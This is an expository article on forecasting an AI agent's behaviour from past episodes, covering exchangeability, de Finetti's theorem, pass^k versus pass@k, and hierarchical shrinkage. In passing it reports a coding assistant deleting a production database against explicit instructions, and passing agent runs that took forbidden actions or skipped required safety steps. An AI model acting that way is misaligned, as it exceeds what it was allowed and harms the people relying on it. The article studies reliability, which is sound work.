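# Predicting an AI agent's future multi-step behaviour from observed episodes of similar tasks

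## The prediction task and the probability it needs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps. It takes an action, such as running a search or calling a payment system, reads the result, and then takes another action. Predicting an agent's behaviour from episodes means using records of many past tasks to assign probabilities to what the agent will do in similar future tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent" in the research literature, but the steps are what matter for forecasting, because a program that answers once and stops has no multi-step behaviour to predict.

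*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) argues that trust in an AI model depends on the user's ability to forecast how it will behave on future inputs. People usually make such forecasts from an explanation of how a system works. Explanations are hard to get for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the written reasoning often doesn't accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer. Records of past behaviour are an obvious alternative basis for forecasts.

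### A refund agent and its episodes

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, sketches a test task of this kind: the agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund up to a set limit and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. Suppose an observer describes the agent's situation at each step with one of two labels, "working" for a fresh piece of the job and "retrying" for a repeat of something that has just failed. Every attempt ends in "success" or "failure". Three invented records:

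| Episode | Actions and what came back | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks identity (match); issues refund (accepted); sends confirmation (delivered) | working → working → working → success |
| 2 | Checks identity (match); issues refund (time-out); issues it again (accepted); sends confirmation (delivered) | working → working → retrying → working → success |
| 3 | Checks identity (database error); checks again (error); checks again (error); stops | working → retrying → retrying → failure |

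An episode is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic calls this a "trial". The trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations in one episode. The middle column shows it in abbreviated form, and a real trajectory can be many thousands of words long. A state is the observer's label for the agent's situation at one step.

That last use of "state" is looser than the textbook one. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning (training agents by trial and error) defines a state as a complete description of the world, with nothing hidden. The label "retrying" leaves out much of that. The agent may be retrying because the payment system is down or because it mistyped an order number, and its prospects differ in the two cases. Extracting useful labels from raw logs is a separate problem.

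The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the next action as a random draw from the policy, given the task and everything that has happened so far in the episode. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It is as much a part of the agent as the model is, because the same model may well act differently if its harness shows it only the last four steps instead of the full history. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat an agent as a pair of one model and one harness.

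An agent and its environment together produce a trajectory. The agent chose to issue the refund in episode 2, but the payment system produced the time-out. In *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, a second language model plays the customer. Its replies are randomly sampled, and the episode ends when it sends a stop message. The refund agent's record is therefore specific to those customers and that payment system. If the payment system starts timing out more often, the agent will retry more often even though its policy is unchanged.

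An agent's behaviour varies even when it repeats the same task. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories from coding agents on 500 real software issues, running each agent ten times per task. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens (words or pieces of words), and these early differences grew into different ways of solving the problem. Language models normally pick each token by a random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Runs differed even at temperature zero, which should remove this randomness, because of small irregularities in the computing hardware and software and in the environment. The observer therefore has to forecast probabilities, because a single predicted trajectory would almost always be wrong in some detail.

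### What one may want to forecast

The targets differ in how much they demand of the record.

- Success or failure. This is the usual figure on leaderboards, and the easiest to estimate.
- The number of steps, and with it time and cost. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) imagines a finance company whose refund agent passes 72% of τ-bench tasks, and which then needs to know how reliable the agent would be with a larger step budget. The 72% cannot answer that.
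- A particular sequence of actions, for instance that the agent verifies identity before it pays. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task and found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied much more in the order. Forecasts of order are accordingly harder than forecasts of the mix.
- A rare harmful act. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding assistant of the company Replit, which deleted a production database against explicit instructions. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would look fine on average.
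- The whole distribution over trajectories, that is, a probability for every course an episode could take. Anyone who had this could read off all the other targets, as Fujikawa and colleagues note for success rates and action frequencies.

An observer can't estimate the last target by counting alone. Even with only two labels, there are 512 ten-step sequences that begin with "working", and a few hundred recorded episodes will miss many of them. To estimate probabilities for the unseen sequences, the observer has to assume some structure.

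### Equal success rates, different behaviour

A success rate does not show how an agent behaves during an episode. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 70 of every 100 episodes and retries at least once in 40 of them. Another agent also succeeds in 70 of every 100 but never retries, and instead hands the case to a human at the first error. A payment request that times out has sometimes gone through anyway, and an agent that repeats the request then pays the customer twice. Only the refund agent exposes the shop to this risk, but an observer who knew only the success rates could not tell which agent to watch.

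Real agents show the same pattern. Fujikawa and colleagues plot the action sequences of 11 models on one task from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. All 11 succeed, some by longer routes than others, though with one run per model some of that difference may be luck. *AgentLens* (2026) graded 1,136 coding trajectories that passed their tests. It rated 20.2% as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which a weak process happened to end in a correct patch. These percentages depend on the paper's choice of thresholds.

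The differences can affect safety as well as quality. Feng and colleagues looked only at coding runs that had passed the functional tests. Of GLM-5.3's passing runs, 30.00% had a safety failure involving a forbidden action, and 56.92% omitted at least one required safety step. In one run by another model, the agent added a "Remember me" login to a web application and passed the tests, but stopped without adding a server-side check to reject expired sessions. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but even rough estimates could not have come from the pass rate.

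### Joint and conditional probability, and independence

The refund agent's 100 episodes are enough to introduce the vocabulary.

| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one retry | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| No retry | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A joint probability is the chance that two things both happen. If we treat the counts as exact, the joint probability of a retry and a success is 20 in 100, or 0.20. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing among the cases where another holds. The probability of success is 20 out of 40, or 0.50, given a retry, and 50 out of 60, or about 0.83, given no retry. The joint probability of 0.20 equals the probability of a retry (0.40) times the probability of success given a retry (0.50).

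Two events are independent when knowing whether one occurred does not change the probability of the other. Their joint probability is then the product of their separate probabilities. For a retry and a success, that product would be 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, but the actual joint probability is 0.20, so the two are dependent. A forecaster who sees the agent start to retry should lower their estimate of the probability of success.

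The multiplication extends to any number of steps, and this is how a whole trajectory gets a probability. Write x for the task, h<sub>t</sub> for the history up to step t, a<sub>t</sub> for the action there and o<sub>t+1</sub> for the observation that follows. In the notation of Fujikawa and colleagues, the probability of a trajectory τ with T actions is

$$P(\tau)=w(x)\,p_0(o_0\mid x)\prod_{t<T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,E(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

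The vertical bar means "given". The factor w is the chance that this task comes up, and p<sub>0</sub> is the chance of the first observation. After that, each step contributes one factor from the policy π and one from the environment E, which together produce the trajectory.

Independence can also hold between episodes. Draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each comes from the same distribution and none carries information about the others, like throws of one die. Anthropic's guide uses this assumption, without naming it, to calculate that an agent with a 75% success rate per trial passes three trials in a row with probability 0.75³, about 42%. By the same arithmetic, if a harmful act has one chance in a thousand per episode, independently each time, then 100 episodes will include no harmful act about nine times in ten, so a clean record can prove little.

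If episodes are i.i.d. and the observer already knows their distribution, past episodes don't help forecast the next one, just as a run of sixes doesn't change the probability of another six on a die known to be fair. Past episodes help only when the observer doesn't know something about the agent or its setting and can learn about it from them.

### Prior, posterior and mixture

Suppose the shop's harness uses one of two payment providers and the observer does not know which. The agent succeeds in 90% of episodes with the reliable provider and 50% with the other. Before seeing any data, the observer assigns each provider a prior probability of one half. The probability that the first episode succeeds is the average of the two rates, 0.70.

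When the first episode succeeds, the observer multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to success, then rescales the results to sum to one. The reliable provider gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the other gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. These rescale to about 0.64 and 0.36, which are called the posterior probabilities. After five successes in a row, the posterior probability of the reliable provider is 0.95, and the forecast probability of success has risen from 0.70 for the first episode to 0.88 for the sixth.

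This arrangement is a mixture, a probability distribution obtained by first drawing an unknown parameter (here the provider) and then generating the data from it. The episodes are independent given the parameter, but dependent for an observer who does not know it, because each success makes the reliable provider more likely and so raises the forecast for the next episode. Five successes in a row have a probability of about 0.31 under this mixture, compared with 0.17 for five independent episodes that each succeed with probability 0.70.

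Bjarnason and colleagues report a far larger gap. The coding model DeepSWE-preview, in a harness called R2E-Gym, succeeded on 34.4% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, all five attempts would succeed on about 0.5% of tasks, and at least one of the five would succeed on about 88%. The measured figures were 15.5% and 52.9%. Tasks differ in difficulty, so a success on one attempt is good evidence that the task is easy for this agent and that the next attempt at it will succeed too. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows that whenever attempts share a hidden condition that affects their success, the i.i.d. formula understates the chance that all of them succeed and overstates the chance that at least one does.

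### A Markov chain for the steps inside an episode

Mixtures describe how episodes hang together. For the steps within one episode the simplest model with any memory is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and on nothing earlier. A transition matrix lists these probabilities, one row for each current state:

| From / to | working | retrying | success | failure |
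|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| retrying | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| success | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to one. The agent never leaves "success" or "failure", so this is an absorbing chain. Episode 2 in the first table went from working to working, retrying, working and success, so its probability, given that it starts in "working", is 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The agent leaves "working" for "retrying" with probability 0.20 and for an end state with probability 0.30, so 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 40% of episodes contain a retry, which agrees with the earlier counts.

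The chain replaces a huge table of trajectory probabilities with six numbers that an observer can estimate by counting, but it relies on strong assumptions. For example, it assumes that a retry after four failed retries is as likely to succeed as the first, even though a real agent can usually see in its own history that the tool has failed five times. The matrix is also unknown in practice, so the observer needs a prior over matrices, just as over payment providers, and must again predict with a mixture.

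All of the above rests on a premise that the records cannot supply. Seventy successes in 100 episodes are logically compatible with an agent that fails every time from the 101st on. The i.i.d. model with an unknown success rate rules that out, but only by assuming a fixed rate, which nobody has ever observed. A weaker premise about the episodes themselves may be enough, such as exchangeability (their order makes no difference to their joint probability). What must an observer assume for an agent's past episodes to be evidence about its future ones?

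## Exchangeable episodes and de Finetti's theorem

Exchangeability means that the order of the episodes carries no information. In symbols, if X<sub>i</sub> stands for the i-th episode, then

$$P(X_1=x_1,\ldots,X_n=x_n)=P(X_1=x_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,X_n=x_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every rearrangement σ of the numbers 1 to n. If one of three refund episodes fails, for example, the failure is equally likely to be the first, the second or the third. The definition doesn't mention a success rate, and it leaves open how probable a failure is.

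### Why exchangeable episodes need not be independent

The observer again doesn't know which of two payment providers the shop uses. Two successes and a failure in a given order have probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 with the reliable provider and 0.5³ = 0.125 with the other. The average is 0.103 whichever episode fails, so the episodes are exchangeable even though they are dependent.

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain that this dependence is informational and that the observer could not learn from the record without it. One customer's successful refund does not cause the next refund to succeed, but it is evidence about the setup that both share.

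Exchangeability still rules a good deal out. Before any results come in, the first episode and the hundredth must have the same probability of success. An agent that improves with practice breaks this condition, and so does a payment system that gets slower over the month. (Whether an observer can justify the assumption for a real agent is a separate question.)

The exchangeability assumption also applies only to whole episodes. The order of steps within an episode matters, since "success" can only come last. Similarly, Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, treat whole documents as exchangeable, but not the tokens within them.

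### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability has a surprisingly strong consequence. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give the modern statement. Suppose an infinite sequence of successes and failures is exchangeable. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for any particular sequence of n results with s successes,

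$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,d\mu(p)$$

The integral is an average over possible success rates p, weighted by μ. Anyone who considers the episodes exchangeable, no matter how many there are, must therefore forecast as if someone had drawn an unknown success rate from μ and then generated independent episodes at that rate. In the payment-provider example, μ puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.5. We assumed that mixture from what we supposed about the shop, but the theorem shows that exchangeability alone implies a mixture of this form.

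Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem to almost any kind of observation. Each X<sub>i</sub> can then be a complete trajectory, and the unknown quantity is a distribution over trajectories instead of a single rate.

Drawing balls from an urn illustrates why the theorem holds. If S of N exchangeable episodes succeed, every arrangement of the successes is equally probable, so the first k episodes behave like k balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, S of them white. If N is much larger than k, putting each ball back before the next draw would make almost no difference. With 700 white balls among 1,000, the chance that three draws are all white is 0.3426 without replacement and 0.3430 with it. Draws with replacement are independent, each with success probability S/N. The observer doesn't know S, and so averages over its possible values. As N grows without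 limit, S/N converges to the rate p, and the observer's distribution for S/N converges to μ.

The parameter p is the proportion of successes that the sequence would converge to if it continued forever. Fortini and Petrone's version of the theorem includes this law of large numbers. The observed frequency converges with probability one, but the observer cannot know the limit in advance. They stress that μ need not describe any physical lottery. An urn has one composition, which nobody chose at random, and the person drawing from it does not know it. Similarly, an agent may have a single fixed policy that nobody chose at random. Ye and Namkoong add that p depends only on the infinite sequence of observable results. Uncertainty about p is therefore uncertainty about episodes that have not happened yet, and an observer can reason about it without believing in a hidden trait such as "competence".

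The theorem guarantees that exchangeable beliefs include a prior μ over success rates, but it does not specify which one. Two observers who both accept exchangeability can therefore hold very different priors.

### Eight successes in ten episodes

The classic choice is the uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Suppose the refund agent then succeeds in 8 of 10 episodes. The posterior density is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)², which is a Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 3. (Beta distributions are a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1. Starting from a uniform prior, the parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one.)

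The probability that the next episode succeeds is the average of this posterior. In general, after s successes in n episodes, it is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Here it gives 9/12, or 0.75. For the next five episodes the observer applies the rule again after each success, because each success is new evidence:

$$\frac{9}{12}\times\frac{10}{13}\times\frac{11}{14}\times\frac{12}{15}\times\frac{13}{16}=\frac{990}{3360}\approx 0.295$$

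Raising 0.75 to the fifth power gives only 0.237 because it keeps the forecast at 0.75 throughout. The forecast should rise to 13/16, or about 0.81, after four more successes.

The shortcut also underestimates the chance that all five episodes fail, giving 0.0010 where the posterior gives 0.0048, nearly five times as much. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) gives a closed formula for such forecasts. If the success rate has a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the chance that k attempts all succeed is B(α + k, β) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. With α = 9, β = 3 and k = 5, the formula reproduces 990/3360.

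### A clean record

The same rule applies to rare harmful acts if "success" means an episode without one. After n clean episodes and no others, the chance that the next is clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the one after that has chance (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance that the next m are all clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After a hundred clean episodes, the probability that the next hundred will all be clean is therefore 101/201, or about 0.50, although the probability that the next one will be clean is 0.99. The observer would need 1,899 clean episodes to raise the probability for the next hundred to 0.95.

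Treating the 0.99 as a known rate makes the long-run forecast too pessimistic. It gives a probability of about 0.37 that the next hundred episodes will all be clean, and about one in 19,000 that the next thousand will be. The uniform prior gives 0.09 for the next thousand, because after a hundred clean episodes there is a fair chance that the agent's true rate of harm is far below 1%.

All these figures depend heavily on the prior. A uniform prior implies that, before seeing any data, the observer expects half of all episodes to include the harmful act, which few people would believe about a product on sale. A Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, another common choice, raises the probability that the next hundred episodes will all be free of the act from 0.50 to 0.71. If an observer instead starts with even odds that the agent never commits the act, and otherwise uses the uniform prior, the same clean record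 gives a probability of 0.995. These forecasts differ only because of the priors, since all three observers regard the episodes as exchangeable and have seen the same data. For common events, the data soon outweigh such differences, but a hundred clean episodes are too few to do so when forecasting a rare event over many future episodes.

### Several attempts at once: pass^k and pass@k

Evaluators of AI agents have names for two of these quantities. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. *τ-bench* introduced it because customer service needs consistency. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several solutions and keep one that works.

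For an agent that rebooks flights with a known success rate of 70%, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calculates that three independent attempts all succeed with probability 34.3%, and that at least one succeeds with probability about 97%. If the rate is uncertain but still averages 70%, all three are more likely to succeed, and at least one is less likely to. The hidden conditions in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* have the same effect.

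The reason is Jensen's inequality. If a function's graph curves upwards, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. Both p<sup>k</sup> and (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> curve upwards between 0 and 1 when k is at least 2. Writing E for the average over the possible rates, we get

$$\text{pass}^k=E[p^k]\ \ge\ (E[p])^k$$

$$\text{pass@}k=1-E[(1-p)^k]\ \le\ 1-(1-E[p])^k$$

Equality holds only if the observer is certain of the rate. For two attempts, the gap in each line is the variance of p. This variance also makes the results of different attempts positively correlated. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives that the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1) when p has a Beta distribution. It is 1/3 under the uniform prior and 1/13 after the ten refund episodes, because the observer is by then less uncertain about the rate.

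Differences in difficulty between tasks have the same effect even if the observer knows every success rate exactly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes a population in which the agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. If the agent tries one randomly chosen task five times, all five attempts succeed with probability 0.082, whereas treating the attempts as independent with a 35% success rate gives 0.35⁵, or about 0.005. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 0.75, compared with 0.88 under independence.

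This result holds only because the five attempts are at the same task. If five customers bring separately drawn tasks, the difficulties are unrelated, so 0.35⁵ is the right answer in this population. A benchmark's pass^5 therefore doesn't give the chance of serving five different customers without a failure. Uncertainty about the agent's overall rate, however, still carries over from one customer to the next.

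The formulas give very different results for current agents. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, with 20 attempts per task. They reset the database before each attempt so that changes made in one attempt would not carry over to the next.

| Model | Average success | All 20 succeed: measured | All 20 succeed: if independent |
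|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 0.0015% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 0.0002% |

The last column is the average raised to the twentieth power. Opus 5 is so far above that figure because it succeeded on every attempt at nearly half the tasks. Retrying also helped less than independence would imply. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.35% of tasks, whereas the formula that assumes independence gives more than 99.999%.

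If the success rate is known, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each attempt, but it can fall much more slowly when the rate is uncertain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that with Beta-distributed rates it shrinks only like k<sup>−α</sup>, where k is the number of attempts. With a uniform distribution it is 1/(k + 1), so the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 1 in 21, compared with about one in a million if the rate is known to be 1/2.

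These quantities are hard to estimate from a few attempts. With 8 successes in 10, the obvious estimate of pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 0.328. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this method is too high on average, again by Jensen's inequality, because chance fluctuations in the observed frequency raise the average of its fifth power. *τ-bench* instead uses the fraction of all five-attempt subsets that contain only successes, here 56/252, or 0.222. This is correct on average whatever the true rate, but it requires at least as many recorded attempts as the forecast covers. The estimate of 0.295 from the uniform prior doesn't have this requirement, but it depends on the prior.

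Tironi and colleagues reduce that dependence by estimating the distribution of success rates from many tasks at once. They used 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per task, and predicted results over 60 trials from only five. On a large set of science questions, the average error for pass^60 and a summary of pass@k was 1.42 percentage points, compared with 13.65 when they used each task's observed success frequency directly. On two smaller collections of mathematics problems, the errors were 4.84 compared with 12.90 for one and 6.55 compared with 14.77 for the other. Direct counting did better when there were enough trials to reach the target number. The tasks were reasoning questions rather than agent episodes, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the mixture method in general than for any particular forecast about agents.

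### When the sequence is finite

De Finetti's theorem assumes an infinite sequence, but an agent runs only finitely many episodes, and for a finite sequence the theorem's conclusion can fail. Suppose two customers each want the last item in stock, and the shop starts an episode for each. Each episode is equally likely to get the item, and the other must fail. Success then failure and failure then success each have probability 1/2, so the episodes are exchangeable.

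No mixture of independent episodes can produce this. Two successes never occur, so the average of p² would have to be zero, which forces the success rate p to be 0, but two failures never occur either, which forces p to be 1. The results are negatively correlated, and a shared unknown rate can only make results agree more often than chance. The observer also could not add a third episode and keep all three exchangeable, because every pair would have to disagree, and at least two of three results must match when there are only two possible values.

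A finite exchangeable sequence is always a mixture of draws without replacement, as Tang (2023), in *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, notes. If it forms part of a much longer exchangeable sequence, the urn argument applies and a mixture of independent draws is nearly right. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman worked out how nearly in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Take the first k of n exchangeable episodes, each with c possible outcomes. The variation distance between their distribution and the closest mixture of i.i.d. episodes is at most

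$$\frac{2ck}{n}\qquad\text{or, for any number of outcomes,}\qquad\frac{k(k-1)}{n}$$

Diaconis and Freedman showed by example that these rates cannot be improved. Variation distance here is twice the largest difference in the probability of any single event, so the error in one forecast probability is at most ck/n or k(k − 1)/2n, half the corresponding bound on the distance. Tang's results give the same halved constants.

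If the shop will handle 1,000 exchangeable refund episodes and the observer cares about success or failure in ten of them, then c = 2, k = 10 and the error is at most 0.02. For 100 episodes the bound is 0.20, too loose to be much use. In the last-item example k and n are both 2, so the formula k(k − 1)/2n gives 0.5. This is exactly the error of the closest mixture, a fair coin, which assigns probability 0.5 to an event that is certain.

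The bounds apply to joint probabilities, so k is 15 when an observer forecasts the next five episodes from the last ten. The observer also has to divide by the probability of the ten episodes already seen, which can magnify the error if that record was unlikely.

*Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2026) shows that exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption can differ greatly for a finite sequence that isn't part of a longer one. For infinite sequences, any test that rejects i.i.d. data at a given significance level also rejects exchangeability at that level. The finite case is different. If an agent works through ten different support tickets once each, in shuffled order, the ticket numbers are exchangeable and all different. Ten independent draws from the same list would all be different with probability at most 10!/10¹⁰, about 0.04%. Vovk also remarks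 that shuffling is an easy way to make data exchangeable. An evaluator can shuffle a test suite but can't shuffle next month's episodes in with last month's.

### Too many trajectories to count

The bound k(k − 1)/2n doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes, so it applies to complete trajectories as well as to successes and failures. For ten trajectories out of 1,000 it is 0.045. A mixture is therefore still a good approximation when each episode is a long sequence of steps, but it is difficult to learn enough about that mixture from the observed episodes.

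Suppose the observer uses ten state labels and each episode lasts twenty steps. There are 10²⁰ possible trajectories, and a million recorded episodes could cover at most one in 10¹⁴ of them. The analogue of the rule of succession adds one to the count of every possible trajectory. After 1,000 episodes, all different, the forecast has barely changed, because the rule gives the recorded trajectories a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ and spreads the rest evenly over the others.

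Real agents use only a tiny part of this space, so a better prior could reasonably give more probability to trajectories already observed. But if it treats whole trajectories as unrelated labels, it gives no basis for ranking a plausible new trajectory above an absurd one, and most new episodes will probably follow new trajectories. In the hotel-booking tasks of Li and colleagues, the agent has 38 tools and a task takes about nine actions. That allows about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ sequences of tool names, not counting what the agent types into each tool or tells the customer.

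Counting works much better for features that recur. Any yes-or-no feature of exchangeable episodes is itself exchangeable, so the binary theorem applies to it. The refund agent retried in 40 of 100 episodes, so with a uniform prior the probability of a retry in the next one is 41/102, or about 0.40. An observer can estimate the probability of "verifies identity before paying" or "hands the case to a human" in the same way. This method doesn't give the probability of a particular unseen sequence. To estimate that, the observer would have to pool evidence from steps inside different trajectories, which requires a further assumption about those steps.

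Treating all episodes as exchangeable also ignores what each task was, which the observer usually knows. If 60 of the 100 episodes were routine refunds and 40 were disputed charges, almost all the retries may have come from the disputes. A forecast of 0.40 would then be too high for the next routine refund and too low for the next dispute.

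## Partial exchangeability across several kinds of task

Suppose the refund agent retried in 4 of its 60 routine refunds and 36 of its 40 disputed charges, and succeeded in 54 of the refunds and 16 of the disputes. With a separate uniform prior on the retry rate for each kind of task, the probability of a retry is 5/62 (0.08) in the next refund and 37/42 (0.88) in the next dispute.

Success rates often differ widely between tasks that look similar. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. The data had 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, so the average over all of them is about 78%. With equal numbers of each, it would be about 66%.

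### De Finetti's weaker condition

De Finetti dealt with this problem in 1938. Fortini and Petrone quote his proposal to divide trials into types, so that "what is judged exchangeable are the events of the same type". Write X<sub>i,j</sub> for the i-th episode of kind j. The episodes are partially exchangeable if

$$P(X_{i,j}=x_{i,j}\ \text{for all } i,j)=P(X_{i,j}=x_{\sigma_j(i),j}\ \text{for all } i,j)$$

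for every choice of rearrangements σ<sub>1</sub>, …, σ<sub>M</sub>, one for each of the M kinds. If one dispute in a batch fails, it makes no difference which one. Exchanging a failed dispute for a successful refund, however, may change the probability of the record.

The representation theorem extends to this case. If each kind could supply episodes without limit, then the probability of a particular record with s<sub>j</sub> successes in n<sub>j</sub> episodes of kind j is

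$$\int \prod_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{s_j}(1-p_j)^{n_j-s_j}\,d\mu(p_1,\ldots,p_M)$$

Each kind of task has its own unknown success rate, and given those rates all the episodes are independent. For complete trajectories, an unknown distribution over trajectories replaces each rate. The prior μ is a joint distribution over all the rates, and it alone determines how much an episode of one kind changes the predictions for another kind.

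### From identical kinds to unrelated ones

De Finetti gave the example of two coins. If they look exactly alike, an observer may treat all tosses as exchangeable. If they are completely different, tosses of one give no information about the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one give some information about the other, but less than the other coin's own tosses.

The same range of cases arises for an agent that handles refunds and exchanges. Let the success rate for each kind be 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, as with the two payment providers earlier. The forecast for the first exchange then depends on how likely the observer thinks it is that the two rates are equal:

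| Probability that the rates are equal | No refunds seen | Five refunds, all successful | Refund rate known to be 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical kinds) | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 (unrelated kinds) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the middle row, no number of observed refunds can raise the forecast above 0.82, because they cannot show whether exchanges resemble refunds. Finding that out requires observing exchanges.

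Fortini and Petrone show that adding records from other kinds of task to a kind's own record never increases the expected squared error of a forecast for that kind. They also show that the other records stop mattering once the kind has enough episodes of its own. The first result takes the expectation under the observer's own prior, so the actual error can still increase if the observer wrongly treats two different kinds as identical.

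### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

A joint prior over the success rates of dozens of kinds of task would be hard to write down directly. A hierarchical model simplifies this by treating each kind's success rate as a draw from a common distribution with unknown parameters. This is reasonable if the kinds are exchangeable, meaning that their names carry no information about their success rates. Fortini and Petrone illustrate the condition with hospitals in a clinical trial. Hospitals that give the same treatment may be exchangeable, but if each gives a different dose, the prior should treat hospitals with similar doses as more alike. For the refund agent, the size of the refund might play the role of the dose.

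Suppose the observer has learned from many kinds of task that success rates follow a Beta(6, 4) distribution. Its mean is 0.60, and about two thirds of kinds have rates between 0.45 and 0.75. The forecast for the first episode of a new kind is therefore 0.60. If the agent succeeds in its first two attempts, the posterior is Beta(8, 4) and the forecast rises to 8/12, or about 0.67, even though the observed frequency is 1. In general, after s successes in n episodes,

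$$\frac{6+s}{10+n}=\frac{n}{n+10}\cdot\frac{s}{n}+\frac{10}{n+10}\cdot 0.60$$

The forecast is a weighted average of the frequency observed for that kind of task and the mean across kinds. Statisticians use the term shrinkage, or partial pooling, for this pull towards the common mean. Here the common distribution has the weight of ten episodes, so it gets most of the weight after two episodes but only a tenth after 90.

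The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the kinds of task differ. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes the Beta distribution by its mean ξ and a dispersion δ between 0 and 1, where α + β = (1 − δ)/δ and the variance between tasks is ξ(1 − ξ)δ. Beta(6, 4) has a mean of 0.6 and a dispersion of 1/11. Beta(60, 40) has the same mean but a dispersion of 1/101, and two successes move its forecast only to 0.61. Beta(0.6, 0.4) also has that mean, but its dispersion is 1/2, and two successes move its forecast to 0.87.

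In this model, results from one kind of task help to predict results from another only because they help the observer estimate the common distribution. An observer who already knew that distribution exactly would learn nothing about one kind from results on another.

### Why the number of kinds matters most

For a kind of task that the agent has never attempted, all the evidence is indirect. Its value depends mainly on how many other kinds the observer has seen. Milletarì and Kundu derive the relevant formula for tasks within a benchmark, and the same algebra applies to kinds. With M kinds and N episodes of each, the variance of the average success rate, as an estimate of the mean across all kinds, is

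$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{N}\right)$$

where τ² is the variance of success rates between kinds. More episodes per kind shrink only the second term, whereas more kinds shrink both.

If the rates for different kinds of task follow a Beta(6, 4) distribution, 1,000 episodes spread over five kinds give an estimate of the mean rate across kinds with a standard error of 0.068. Unlimited episodes of the same five kinds would reduce the standard error only to 0.066, but spreading the 1,000 episodes over 100 kinds would reduce it to 0.021.

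The formula assumes that the kinds are independent draws from the population the observer cares about. Milletarì and Kundu warn that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different model, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Ten slight variations on a refund request are much less informative than ten unrelated jobs.

Knowing the mean exactly would still leave the new kind's own rate uncertain, which matters for forecasts of several episodes. Five successes in a row on a new kind have probability 0.126 if its rate follows Beta(6, 4), compared with 0.078 if the rate were exactly 0.60.

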